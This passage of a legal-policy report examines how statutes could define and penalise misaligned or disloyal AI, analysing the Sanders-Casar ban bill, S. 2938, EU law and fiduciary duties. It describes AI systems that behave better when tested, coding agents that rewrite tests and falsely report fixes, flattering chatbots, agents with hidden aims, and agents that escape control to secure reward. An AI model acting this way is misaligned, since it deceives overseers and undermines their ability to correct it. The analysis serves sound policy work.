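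The definition of a defeat device covered software because it described what the device did, so prosecutors did not need a new law for each new kind of switch. But carmakers used the exceptions, and some designed emissions controls that worked fully only in mild weather, arguing that this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that one such system, fully effective only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, was a defeat device.

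The ban on emissions defeat devices is the closest precedent for a rule about models that recognise tests and behave better during them. It partly avoids the difficulty of proving intention, because investigators can compare a product's performance in tests with its performance in use. But engineers had written Volkswagen's switch, so investigators could look for it in the code and ask who had approved it. A model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone writing such a switch.

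### Machines that go on learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) already contains a design-based rule about AI. Its list of higher-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An example might be a sensor system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm before it hits them. An independent body must assess such a component before sale, whatever kind of machine it is for. For most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, by contrast, providers check their own systems.

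The European Commission's 2021 proposal referred to AI systems that ensure safety functions. Parliament and the Council replaced this with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour, which is closer to the feature that worried them, since traditional safety checks assume that a machine will keep behaving as it did when it was tested. But the new wording is not entirely clear. A system that learns from data before sale and never changes afterwards uses machine learning, but it is debatable whether its behaviour is still "evolving".

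The regulation also deals with something close to misalignment. It requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and that people be able to correct the machine at any time. A factory robot has a fairly obvious task and a space that engineers can mark on the floor, but a general-purpose assistant with internet access has neither.

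The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text), so it is an example of early legislation but has no record of success yet.

### Ways of drafting for the unknown

Drafters have five main methods for dealing with technology they cannot fully foresee, and they often combine them:

- defining the target by someone's purpose, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention;
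- defining it by function, as with defeat devices;
- defining it by a listed feature, as in the 1992 recording law;
- stating the rule's aim in its text; and
- reviewing the rule often.

Technical features listed in a law are the easiest criteria to check, but they tend to become outdated the fastest. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of American export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 a computer counted as a supercomputer if it could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government raised this limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that were faster than most supercomputers, so no limit would have worked. The government still kept the measure until 2006. The compute thresholds in current AI laws could become outdated in the same way.

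A definition based on function lasts longer but can easily be too broad. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of artificial intelligence covered the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators soon pointed out that the law applied to ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the definition and write a more detailed one.

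Legislators can also try to write laws without proxies. The Sherman Act, the basis of American competition law, makes contracts in restraint of trade illegal. Courts have spent more than a century working out which contracts it covers. That may be tolerable for a law about business agreements, but an AI developer would want to know before release whether its model was legal.

Stating a law's aim takes less effort, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends it for AI laws, especially those with compute thresholds. A purpose clause can direct courts to read unclear terms in light of the aim. For example, a sentence in the Outer Space Treaty about peacetime threats could have settled the argument over FOBS. According to the article, there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work. Legislators must also agree on an aim. In the Rio case, the record companies emphasised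 the control of copying, while the court found that the law's main purpose was to protect personal use.

Regular review can correct mistakes in any of these definitions, but many agencies treat it as a formality. American controls on exports of AI chips to China are a better example. After the first rules appeared in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there. A year later the Commerce Department banned the modified chips and waived the usual waiting period so that the new rule took effect within a week.

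The department could do this because Nvidia sold the chips openly. Hidden goals are harder to review, since regulators who see no incidents might conclude that a rule is working when it misses most of the systems it was meant to cover. Treaties are also much harder to update than regulations. Diplomats took 12 years to write a ban on FOBS into SALT II, and the ban never entered into force.

### What carries over to AI

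Human Rights Watch presented the laser protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, and thought the case for an early ban was stronger because such weapons would be revolutionary. In response, Crootof listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, drawing on her own historical research and a similar study by Sean Watts. They include clear limits on what the ban covers, a good understanding of the weapon's effects, other ways to achieve the same military aim, and a way to identify violations. She found that only one of the twelve, pressure from civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

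Misaligned AI meets some of these conditions better than autonomous weapons do. Armies want autonomous weapons, but developers have no reason to want a model with goals that nobody chose. A ban would in principle take nothing useful from them, but a developer that could not tell whether its model was misaligned might have to delay a very useful product. The laser negotiators had an easier task because they could ban one kind of laser and still allow range-finders. Disloyalty is different because a company can earn money from steering its customers, and a secret loyalty could be extremely valuable to whoever planted it.

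The timing is also fairly good. Governments are most likely to accept an early ban when manufacture and use seem imminent, according to an article on autonomous weapons by ICRC (2019). The agent attacks of 2026 have probably brought misaligned agents to that point or beyond it. Secret loyalties are closer to where blinding lasers were around 1990, when experts thought the weapons were feasible but most governments had taken little notice.

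Two other conditions are less favourable for regulating AI. Blinding lasers, chemical weapons, defeat devices and secret loyalties are all designed deliberately, but misalignment usually is not. The effects of the older technologies were also much easier to observe than those of a disloyal assistant, because a doctor can examine a blinded soldier and a researcher can measure a car's exhaust.

Some of Crootof's conditions matter less for national or European law, because they concern what states will agree to give up. The EU does not need AI companies' consent to regulate them, just as it did not need carmakers' consent to ban defeat devices. But enforcing such a ban still depends on someone finding the violations. Volkswagen sold cars with illegal software in the United States for about seven years before regulators publicly accused it, even though the rule against defeat devices was decades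 old.

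## Can a statute define a misaligned system precisely enough to enforce?

Regulators could define a defeat device in one sentence because they knew what it did to a car. Misaligned AI is harder to define because legislators must first decide whether to define it by its goals, behavior, capabilities, training or the damage it causes. These definitions would cover different systems, and some would be much easier to enforce than others.

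### Five definitions and three systems

A one-sentence definition of each kind might read as follows:

- By goals: a misaligned system is an AI system that pursues an objective that neither its developer nor its user intended.
- By behaviour: a misaligned system is an AI system that repeatedly disobeys its instructions, uses access nobody gave it, or deceives the people it works for about what it has done.
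- By capabilities: a misaligned system is an AI system that is able to deceive its developer and evade the developer's control, whether or not it is inclined to.
- By training method: a misaligned system is an AI system that its developer has trained to choose actions by their expected results over more than a week.
- By effects: a misaligned system is an AI system that has caused injury, serious damage or a computer break-in by acting in a way its developer and user did not intend.

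These sentences are illustrations, but a bill in Congress uses the capabilities approach, and a group of researchers has proposed a ban based on training method.

Three systems show how the definitions differ. The first is a chatbot that flatters its users, even praising bad business plans, because its developer trained it on users' ratings and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The second is a coding agent that cannot fix a faulty program, so it rewrites the tests to make the program pass and reports the fault as fixed. The third is a highly capable agent that, like the office-scheduling agent, picked up a hidden aim of gathering access to accounts. It has never acted on this aim, because developers would retrain it if they noticed.

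The goals definition comes closest to what people mean by misalignment, but it is hard to apply to the chatbot. The developer rewarded the chatbot for winning approval, and it wins approval, so in one sense it does what the developer intended. It is misaligned only if "intended" refers to the honest advice that the developer hoped the ratings would produce. The coding agent raises the same question, because its developer rewarded it for passing tests. A statute could tie "intended" to whatever the developer has published about how the system should behave. That would settle many cases, but it would also let developers reduce their legal exposure by publishing something vague.

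The behaviour definition clearly covers the coding agent, which lied about its work. It misses the chatbot, which misleads people about their business plans, not its own actions. A drafter could extend the definition to any deception of users, but it would then cover a chatbot that politely compliments a child's drawing. Both versions miss the agent with the hidden aim, because it has not misbehaved.

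| Definition | Flattering chatbot | Coding agent that cheats | Capable agent with a hidden aim | Harmless systems it might also cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Depends on what "intended" means | Probably covered | Covered, if anyone can show the aim | Systems with trivial unintended habits |
| **Behaviour** | Missed | Covered | Missed | Agents that exceed their access because of a badly written instruction |
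| **Capabilities** | Missed, unless the underlying model is very capable | Missed, unless the underlying model is very capable | Covered | Well-behaved models of equal ability |
| **Training method** | Missed | Covered only if its training rewarded results over more than a week | Covered only if its training rewarded results over more than a week | Well-behaved agents trained on long projects |
| **Effects** | Missed until it seriously harms someone | Missed until its faulty code does serious damage | Missed | Few |

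The agent with the hidden aim is the most dangerous of the three and the hardest to cover. Definitions based on capabilities or training method can cover it, but they treat it the same as an honest agent with the same abilities and training. Only a definition based on goals separates the two, and applying it requires establishing what the agent's goals are, which may be impossible.

### A ban based on training method

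The best-known proposal to regulate by training method is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues. The paper concerns "long-term planning agents". It defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its reward over a long period.

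Suppose that people control an agent's reward and may at some point withhold it. An agent that plans well enough would expect to collect more reward if people could not interfere, so it has an incentive to deceive them or take control from them whenever it gets the chance. On this argument, the training method itself gives a sufficiently capable agent a reason to escape control, even if the agent never acquires a strange goal.

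Cohen and colleagues also argued that testing would not solve the problem. A capable agent may recognise a test that gives it no real opportunity to escape and behave well, which makes the test uninformative, but giving it a real opportunity is dangerous. They therefore proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Regulators would decide which capabilities were dangerous, estimate the resources needed to produce an agent with those capabilities, and treat any agent built with that level of resources as dangerous.

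The incidents of 2026 partly support the argument about testing. Tests revealed a great deal about Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents, but mostly because the testers had, by mistake or deliberately, left them able to reach real targets.

A practical advantage of this kind of ban is that developers can tell whether it applies from how they trained a system, without having to interpret the system's motives. But a statute would have to define "long" as a specific length of time, and any choice would be somewhat arbitrary. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train agents for extended tasks, so a limit of an hour might cover many ordinary coding products, while a limit of a year might cover nothing. An agent trained only on short tasks might still learn to combine them into a longer plan. The drafters would also have to decide whether to cover a model trained to copy the answers of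 a long-term planning agent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and others, 2025) proposes an alternative to such agents, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could build this if a ban took effect, though companies sell agents because customers want AI to do work as well as answer questions.

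*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, describes a training method that rewards an agent for each step according to how useful a supervisor thinks it will be later, and not for the eventual result. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, and the new method avoided this. These experiments were small, but they suggest that a law about training could encourage a safer method as well as forbid a dangerous one. The law would have to define the two methods precisely enough to tell them apart, because both can produce an agent that appears to plan ahead.

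### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

S. 5493, the bill Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, takes the capabilities approach. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

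This is a little narrower than the summary that Sanders and Casar published three weeks earlier, which also covered systems that "match" human performance or that someone could easily modify to do so. Neither version's basic definition specifies which humans the system is compared with. Outperforming an average adult at most tasks is a much less demanding standard than outperforming the best specialist in each field.

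The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and this ban is more relevant to misalignment. According to Reason, an American libertarian magazine, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

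Any one of these traits would make a system illegal. The bill would probably cover the capable agent with the hidden aim, and it might cover the coding agent if that agent could do AI research. It might even cover the flattering chatbot, since any fluent chatbot has the capacity to deceive people, such as by bluffing at poker when asked. A court could read the trait more narrowly, but a developer would have to decide whether to build the system before any court had ruled.

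Liability extends beyond the company that trained the system, because no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of the traits. Deployment includes internal use. A venture capital fund could therefore be liable, as could a university that kept a copy of a model for research. Recklessness is enough, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they knowingly disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

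Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that the bill defines this as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, about the same threshold as the EU's. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. This part of the bill would be much easier to apply than the list of traits, because officials could count operations.

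### Would it outlaw systems already in use?

Reason objects that the bill would criminalise current AI for what future systems might do. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits, so it appears to ban current models if the sponsors are right about them.

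Other evidence supports this reading. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that in August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that 26% is not automation of "the process" as a whole, but the bill also covers a system that greatly accelerates research, without giving a figure for "greatly".

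Anthropic's safety policy includes a numerical threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Cotra concluded from a METR report that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently. A few days later, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The number narrowed the disagreement, but people still had to judge what caused the increase and how fast capabilities would improve.

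Reason also objects that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Casar has made banning it a priority for the next Congress and pointed to this bill when asked how such a ban would work. The objection is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it is less serious because a prosecutor could rely on the trait about AI research without using the term.

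The objection to recklessness is weaker for misalignment. Nobody intends a model to acquire a hidden goal, so a law that punished only intentional violations would almost never apply. A recklessness standard would cover a developer that saw warning signs and carried on, but not clearly one that avoided looking for them, since it might not know of any particular risk. A negligence standard would cover that developer too, but it would be harsh to imprison people for failing to notice something that experts struggle to detect.

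To support the bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites attacks in 2026 by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also quotes each company's commitments to pause or stop development if its technology outran its safeguards, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Casar told reporters that no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

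This case also gives a reason to ban precursors. If superintelligence could not be controlled, a law that applied only after someone built it would be useless, so legislators must choose an earlier trigger. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a public petition, adds that laws often regulate categories that need expert interpretation. That is true, but many such laws let an agency interpret the category and give companies a chance to comply before anyone faces prison.

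The sponsors may want a less strict rule than the ban on precursors suggests. In their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which implies that developers could repair existing models. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. A transition period in which developers could report and correct a listed trait would make the ban more consistent with those statements and answer part of Reason's objection.

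It would not satisfy opponents who reject the whole approach. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, did not endorse the ban either and wanted a more measured approach.

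In remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Congressman Casar defined superintelligence differently from the bill, as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This is much closer to loss of control, and it would exclude a highly capable system that people could still switch off. As a legal definition, though, it might apply only when enforcement was no longer possible. The bill's test of ability would apply earlier, but it would also ban many systems that people can control.

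### Testing before defining

U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, also defines superintelligence but uses the term for a different purpose. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI systems to take part. They would have to hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

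Whether these duties apply depends on the computing power used to train a system. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, though the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition for Congress to approve. The state laws use the same figure, so the bill would probably miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The Sanders and Casar threshold is ten times lower.

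S. 2938 lists the "adverse AI incidents" that testers should look for. They include loss-of-control scenarios, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators. The coding agent's false report seems to fit this definition, and the agent with the hidden aim would fit it once it lied to its developers. The flattering chatbot deceives its users, so it fits only if a user counts as an operator.

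S. 2938 defines superintelligence much as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does, by reference to human cognitive performance. But LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes that the bill also refers to the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. That would exclude a system that answers hard questions very well but cannot carry out a project by itself. It also brings the definition closer to the long-term planning agents that worried Cohen and colleagues.

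A mistake in either definition would matter much less under S. 2938, because no one's imprisonment would depend on whether a system was superintelligent or had schemed. The testers would use these terms to decide what to measure, and the department would report to Congress within 360 days on possible permanent rules, including standards and licensing. If testers disagreed about whether some behaviour counted as scheming, they could describe it and let Congress decide what to do.

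The bill's weakness is that its own ban on release depends on whether a developer takes part in the programme, not on the results. A developer could submit a model, watch it deceive the testers and still release it. The duty to take part starts early, because a company counts as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so it would give the government information about an agent used only internally without stopping the company from using it.

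### Vague criminal laws in the United States

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from imprisoning someone under a law too vague to follow. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a criminal law is invalid if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning" and differ about how it applies. Later decisions added the concern that a vague law lets police and prosecutors choose whom to punish.

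The most relevant precedent for a law about dangerous AI is probably *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal statute gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes that involved a "serious potential risk" of physical injury. Judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit such a crime and then estimate how risky that would be. The Supreme Court struck down this part of the statute because it left too much uncertainty about how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

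The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has a similar problem. A jury would have to imagine a chain of future research and decide whether some present ability might contribute to it, and almost any improvement in AI might. The list of six traits makes the bill easier to defend, particularly if a court reads the list as complete, because the jury would then only have to decide whether the system had a listed trait. "Greatly accelerate" would still be hard to apply, but the capacity to help design a biological weapon is reasonably concrete.

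Scientific disagreement can make the problem worse. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that threatened doctors with criminal penalties if they failed to take certain precautions when a fetus "may be viable". Doctors could reasonably disagree about viability, and the law did not make clear whose judgment counted. It also allowed the state to punish a doctor for an honest mistake. Requiring recklessness would give AI developers more protection than those doctors had, and courts treat such requirements as a partial remedy for vagueness. But recklessness means disregarding a known risk, and it is difficult for developers to know that a system might fit a definition if nobody can tell what the definition means.

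The Court is more tolerant of vague rules when they apply to businesses, especially if the penalties are civil. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it upheld an ordinance that required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to check the law before they act, and can often ask the authorities what it means. This tolerance would help the testing duties in S. 2938 and the charters in the Sanders and Casar bill more than it would help a crime with a 20-year prison term.

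In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when people cannot tell which fact it makes decisive, not merely when that fact is hard to prove. This supports the behaviour definition. Everyone would know that investigators had to show that an agent used access nobody gave it, even though this might be hard to prove.

The goals definition would be harder to enforce because researchers disagree about what it means for a model to have a goal and how to find one. One expert might describe the flattering chatbot as pursuing approval, while another might describe it as repeating patterns that earned high ratings. Even if they agreed about every answer the chatbot had given, they could still disagree about whether the law covered it.

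### Legal certainty in the EU

The EU's principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise, and their application foreseeable to those they affect. It applies to all EU law, and the Court of Justice applies it particularly strictly to rules with financial consequences. For criminal offences, Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also bars punishment for something that was not an offence when the person did it. The AI Act relies mainly on administrative fines, but they are large enough that companies would invoke these principles.

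European courts accept a fair amount of general language in legislation. In the *Intertanko* case of 2008, shipping organisations challenged a directive that required member states to punish ship pollution caused by "serious negligence" without defining the term. The Court of Justice upheld the directive, noting that national legal systems already used the idea of negligence. It explained that "serious negligence" meant an obvious breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met.

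Courts also expect professionals to take more care in working out what a law covers. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicinal products without being a pharmacist. The products included vitamin C, and French courts had disagreed about whether such products were medicines. The manager argued that the definition was too unclear, but lost, partly because a professional could take legal advice and be expected to assess the risk with special care. The court is separate from the EU, but its decisions guide the interpretation of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

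A large AI developer would probably get less sympathy than a supermarket manager, because it employs lawyers and knows more about its models than any regulator. But legal advice helps only when lawyers have something to interpret. A lawyer can study past cases to predict how a court will treat vitamin C, but could say very little about whether a neural network "pursues" an objective.

EU institutions can also make a broad rule more precise after it takes effect. The Commission can issue guidelines with examples, as it has done for high-risk systems, and can change some technical details, such as the compute threshold. A definition based on training method would suit this arrangement well, since legislators could set the basic rule and let the Commission adjust the time limit. However, suddenly cutting the limit from a year to an hour would upset companies that had reasonably relied on it.

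The EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use much looser terms, such as "misalignment with human intent", because its signatories use them to decide what to assess. If legislators put that phrase in a provision backed by fines, they would have to specify how far a model had to depart from human intent and whose intent counted, since a chatbot that flatters its users may be giving them exactly what they want.

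### Which definitions could carry a penalty

The definition based on effects would have the least trouble in either legal system, because courts already decide who caused an injury or broke into a computer. But it would apply only after the agent with the hidden aim had done harm. The definition based on training method would also do well if it set a numerical threshold, since developers would know in advance whether the law covered them. However precise the law, though, imprisoning everyone who trains an agent on long projects would be out of proportion to what most of those agents are likely to do.

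The capabilities definition, "able to evade the developer's control", means little unless the law specifies the controls, the tools available to the system and how hard testers must try to draw the ability out. If the law named a test and a passing score, the definition would be clear enough to decide which systems need a licence. Developers might then train their models to do well on that test, so a regulator would need the power to change it.

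The behaviour definition offers the best basis for serious penalties, with a few changes. "Repeatedly" needs a number or a description, and one attempt to break into a hospital's computers should be enough. The law should also punish what a developer does about the behaviour, since the system itself cannot go to prison. A workable offence might read:

> A developer commits an offence if it releases or continues to use an AI system that it knows has, without authorisation, entered a computer, disabled a safeguard or falsified a record of its own actions, and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent a recurrence.

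This would cover a company that knew its coding agent falsified test results and kept selling it without trying to fix the problem. It would not cover the company on the day it discovered the cheating, which should make developers less afraid to look for such problems. "Reasonable steps" is open to argument, but courts in both systems are used to deciding what a careful business would have done. A legislature could replace "knowing" with "reckless" to reach companies that ignored strong warning signs.

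The offence would not cover the flattering chatbot, which seems right for a criminal law, because consumer protection rules can deal with many misleading products at less cost. It would also not cover the agent with the hidden aim, and redrafting could not change that while the agent behaved well. To cover that agent, legislators would need a lighter duty, such as compulsory testing, for every system above a certain level of capability or trained in a certain way. Developers of honest agents would also have to pay for the tests, but that is much easier to justify than imprisoning them.

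## What would a rule against disloyal AI say?

Legislators who want to regulate disloyal AI can borrow from existing law. Courts have long decided whether a lawyer or trustee betrayed a client or beneficiary, but they have almost never had to decide what goal a neural network pursues. A rule about loyalty must specify whom the system serves, though, and for a commercial AI system there are often several candidates.

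### Loyal to whom?

Suppose a software firm builds a shopping assistant, a retailer puts it on its website, and a customer asks it for a washing machine for under €500. Two machines would suit her. One comes from an outside manufacturer, costs €420 and earns the retailer €30. The other is sold under the retailer's own brand, costs €480, breaks down more often and earns the retailer €110.

The customer would be better off with the first machine, but the retailer would rather sell her the second. The software firm takes a percentage of every sale the assistant makes, so it earns slightly more if she buys the more expensive machine and nothing if she leaves to think it over. She might do even better to buy a €15 part for her old machine, but neither company has much reason to want the assistant to say so.

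It isn't obvious that the assistant should be on her side. A human sales assistant works for the shop, and most customers know that. An assistant that favours the shop's own brand looks more disloyal if it promises to find "the best machine for you".

In *AI Loyalty by Design*, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021) ask, "for whom does an AI system work?" They point out that a system's creator, the business that operates it and its users may want different things. For systems where high loyalty is appropriate, they want designers to make the system primarily and transparently benefit its users, or at least disclose unavoidable conflicts. A legislator would still have to decide which systems those are. A retailer's own assistant seems a weaker candidate than one that the customer pays for and uses at different shops.

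In 2020, Aguirre and colleagues had already asked designers to minimise and disclose conflicts of interest. Under such a rule, the retailer would have to stop the assistant from taking profit margins into account, or tell the customer that it does. They also wanted designers to reveal a system's goals and, preferably, let users adjust trade-offs, such as the one between price and speed.

The same paper recommends business models in which a company earns money from people using the assistant, whatever it recommends. A flat monthly fee would remove the software firm's interest in the more expensive washing machine, but not the retailer's. Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, notes that this kind of solution works only when the person who pays is also the person the system affects. A hospital may buy a system that helps decide how to treat its patients, just as the retailer pays for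 the shopping assistant.

### What lawyers mean by loyalty

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interests, such as a trustee, a lawyer or, in many places, a doctor or financial adviser. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two justifications for this duty: the client is vulnerable because the fiduciary has more knowledge and power, and no contract could cover every decision an expert will have to make. Both apply to many AI assistants. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that people may not know their agent has a conflict of interest, so a duty of loyalty is useful partly because it reveals conflicts before anyone exploits them.

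According to Boine, the duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to avoid conflicts between the interests of the person they serve and their own interests or those of others they serve, and to give up any profit from a conflicted transaction. The duty of care is separate and mostly concerns competence. The shopping assistant would fail in its duty of care if it recommended a bad washing machine because its reliability data was out of date, but it would be disloyal if it did so because of the profit margin.

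This distinction matters because disloyalty need not injure anyone. Boine borrows an example from the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards. The American retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant and found that they disliked coupons that revealed this. It began hiding the coupons among irrelevant ones, for wine glasses and lawnmower blades, so the women would use them without realising what Target knew. Hartzog and Richards thought this clearly violated a duty of loyalty but had nothing to do with a duty of care.

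A fiduciary rule could therefore apply to commercial steering without proof that it had cost consumers money. Such proof is very hard to collect. Under the rule about profits, the retailer might have to give up what it earned on the own-brand machine even if the machine never broke down.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, also argues that a company can breach these duties without harming users, and that each company's duties depend on what it controls. A company that sets a system's training goals must set them loyally, while one that controls monitoring and updates owes duties of care and good faith. Companies that share control share the duties. The software firm would then answer for training the assistant to maximise sales, and the retailer for telling it to favour own-brand products.

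In their Stanford HAI brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues would classify both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent as fiduciaries, especially in high-stakes settings. Lange's approach seems fairer to a developer that never saw the retailer's instructions. But it is harder on the customer, who would have to find out which company made the decision before knowing whom to sue.

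A user might not be able to sue. On Lange's account, a company becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act in the user's interest, which it can do through a product's design as well as in words. The undertaking is stronger if people use the product for sensitive advice or companionship, confide in it, and return to it over a long period. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets these tests after months of ordinary use. Asking one question about washing machines on a retailer's website probably isn't enough.

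The idea also appears in EU law, although the vocabulary is Anglo-American. Benthall and Shekman point to the Data Governance Act of 2022, which regulates companies that help people manage access to their personal data. According to one of its recitals, such companies should "bear fiduciary duty towards the individuals". An EU law on AI assistants could build on that.

### Making companies disclose their conflicts

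Disclosure is the mildest of the three main forms a loyalty rule could take. In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* proposed adding one sentence to the draft law: "Providers shall explicitly state possible conflicts of interest of the AI system." FLI had requested a less concrete version of this disclosure in 2020. FLI argued that consumers lose out when a provider has an undisclosed deal with another business, and that protection would matter more as AI took over medical, legal and financial services.

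The sentence is not in the final Act. FLI had proposed it for Article 52, which became Article 50. That article requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but does not require them to mention conflicts of interest.

FLI's wording would have let companies comply with a standard paragraph that gave customers no useful information, because almost any commercial product has "possible" conflicts of interest. It also put the duty on the provider. If the software firm supplied the shopping assistant under its own name, it would have had to describe conflicts that depended on the retailer's profit margins, which the firm might not know.

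Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough. They expect companies to bury the information in the terms of use, which nobody reads, or, where the law forbids that, to show people so many notices that they ignore them all. A narrower rule might do better. For example, it could require a short line beside the washing machine saying that the shop earns €80 more on this model than on the alternative, which the customer could act on.

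### A duty to put the user first

A stricter law would make the company act in the user's interests. North Carolina has come closest to writing such a duty for chatbots. Senator Burgin filed S 624 in March 2025, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). The bill combined a duty of loyalty with licences for chatbots that deal with health information. It was still in committee a year later, according to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026).

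In May 2026, Burgin introduced a second bill, S 963, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026). It bars companies from processing data or designing chatbots "in ways that significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". The trusting parties are, roughly, users who give the company personal information. Seven more specific duties follow. For example, a company may not use a chatbot to influence people towards results against their best interests, and some companies must try to prevent users from becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The bill covers most businesses that offer chatbots in the state and have either annual revenue above $100,000 or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States.

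The weak point is the definition of "best interests" as the interests "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention" to the company. The definition identifies which interests count but gives a judge no way to decide what is best for someone. The washing-machine customer has an interest in a low price, but also in reliability, quick delivery and low electricity bills. The judge would also have to decide whether an extra €60 for a less reliable machine amounts to a "significant" conflict.

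Aguirre and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and suggested separating clear disloyalty, such as a poor recommendation that earns the system's creator a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are merely unclear. A statute could cover only clear disloyalty by forbidding a company to let its own gain influence a recommendation made on a user's behalf. An investigator would then check whether profit margins affected the ranking, without having to decide which washing machine was best.

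Few state legislators have taken up the idea. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a list of state bills last updated in June 2026, includes only S 624 under the heading "Duty of Loyalty". Most of the other bills aim to protect minors from extreme harms or manipulative features. Another North Carolina senator, Batch, tried to add a similar duty of loyalty to House Bill 301 in 2026, but the North Carolina General Assembly (2026) lists the amendment as tabled.

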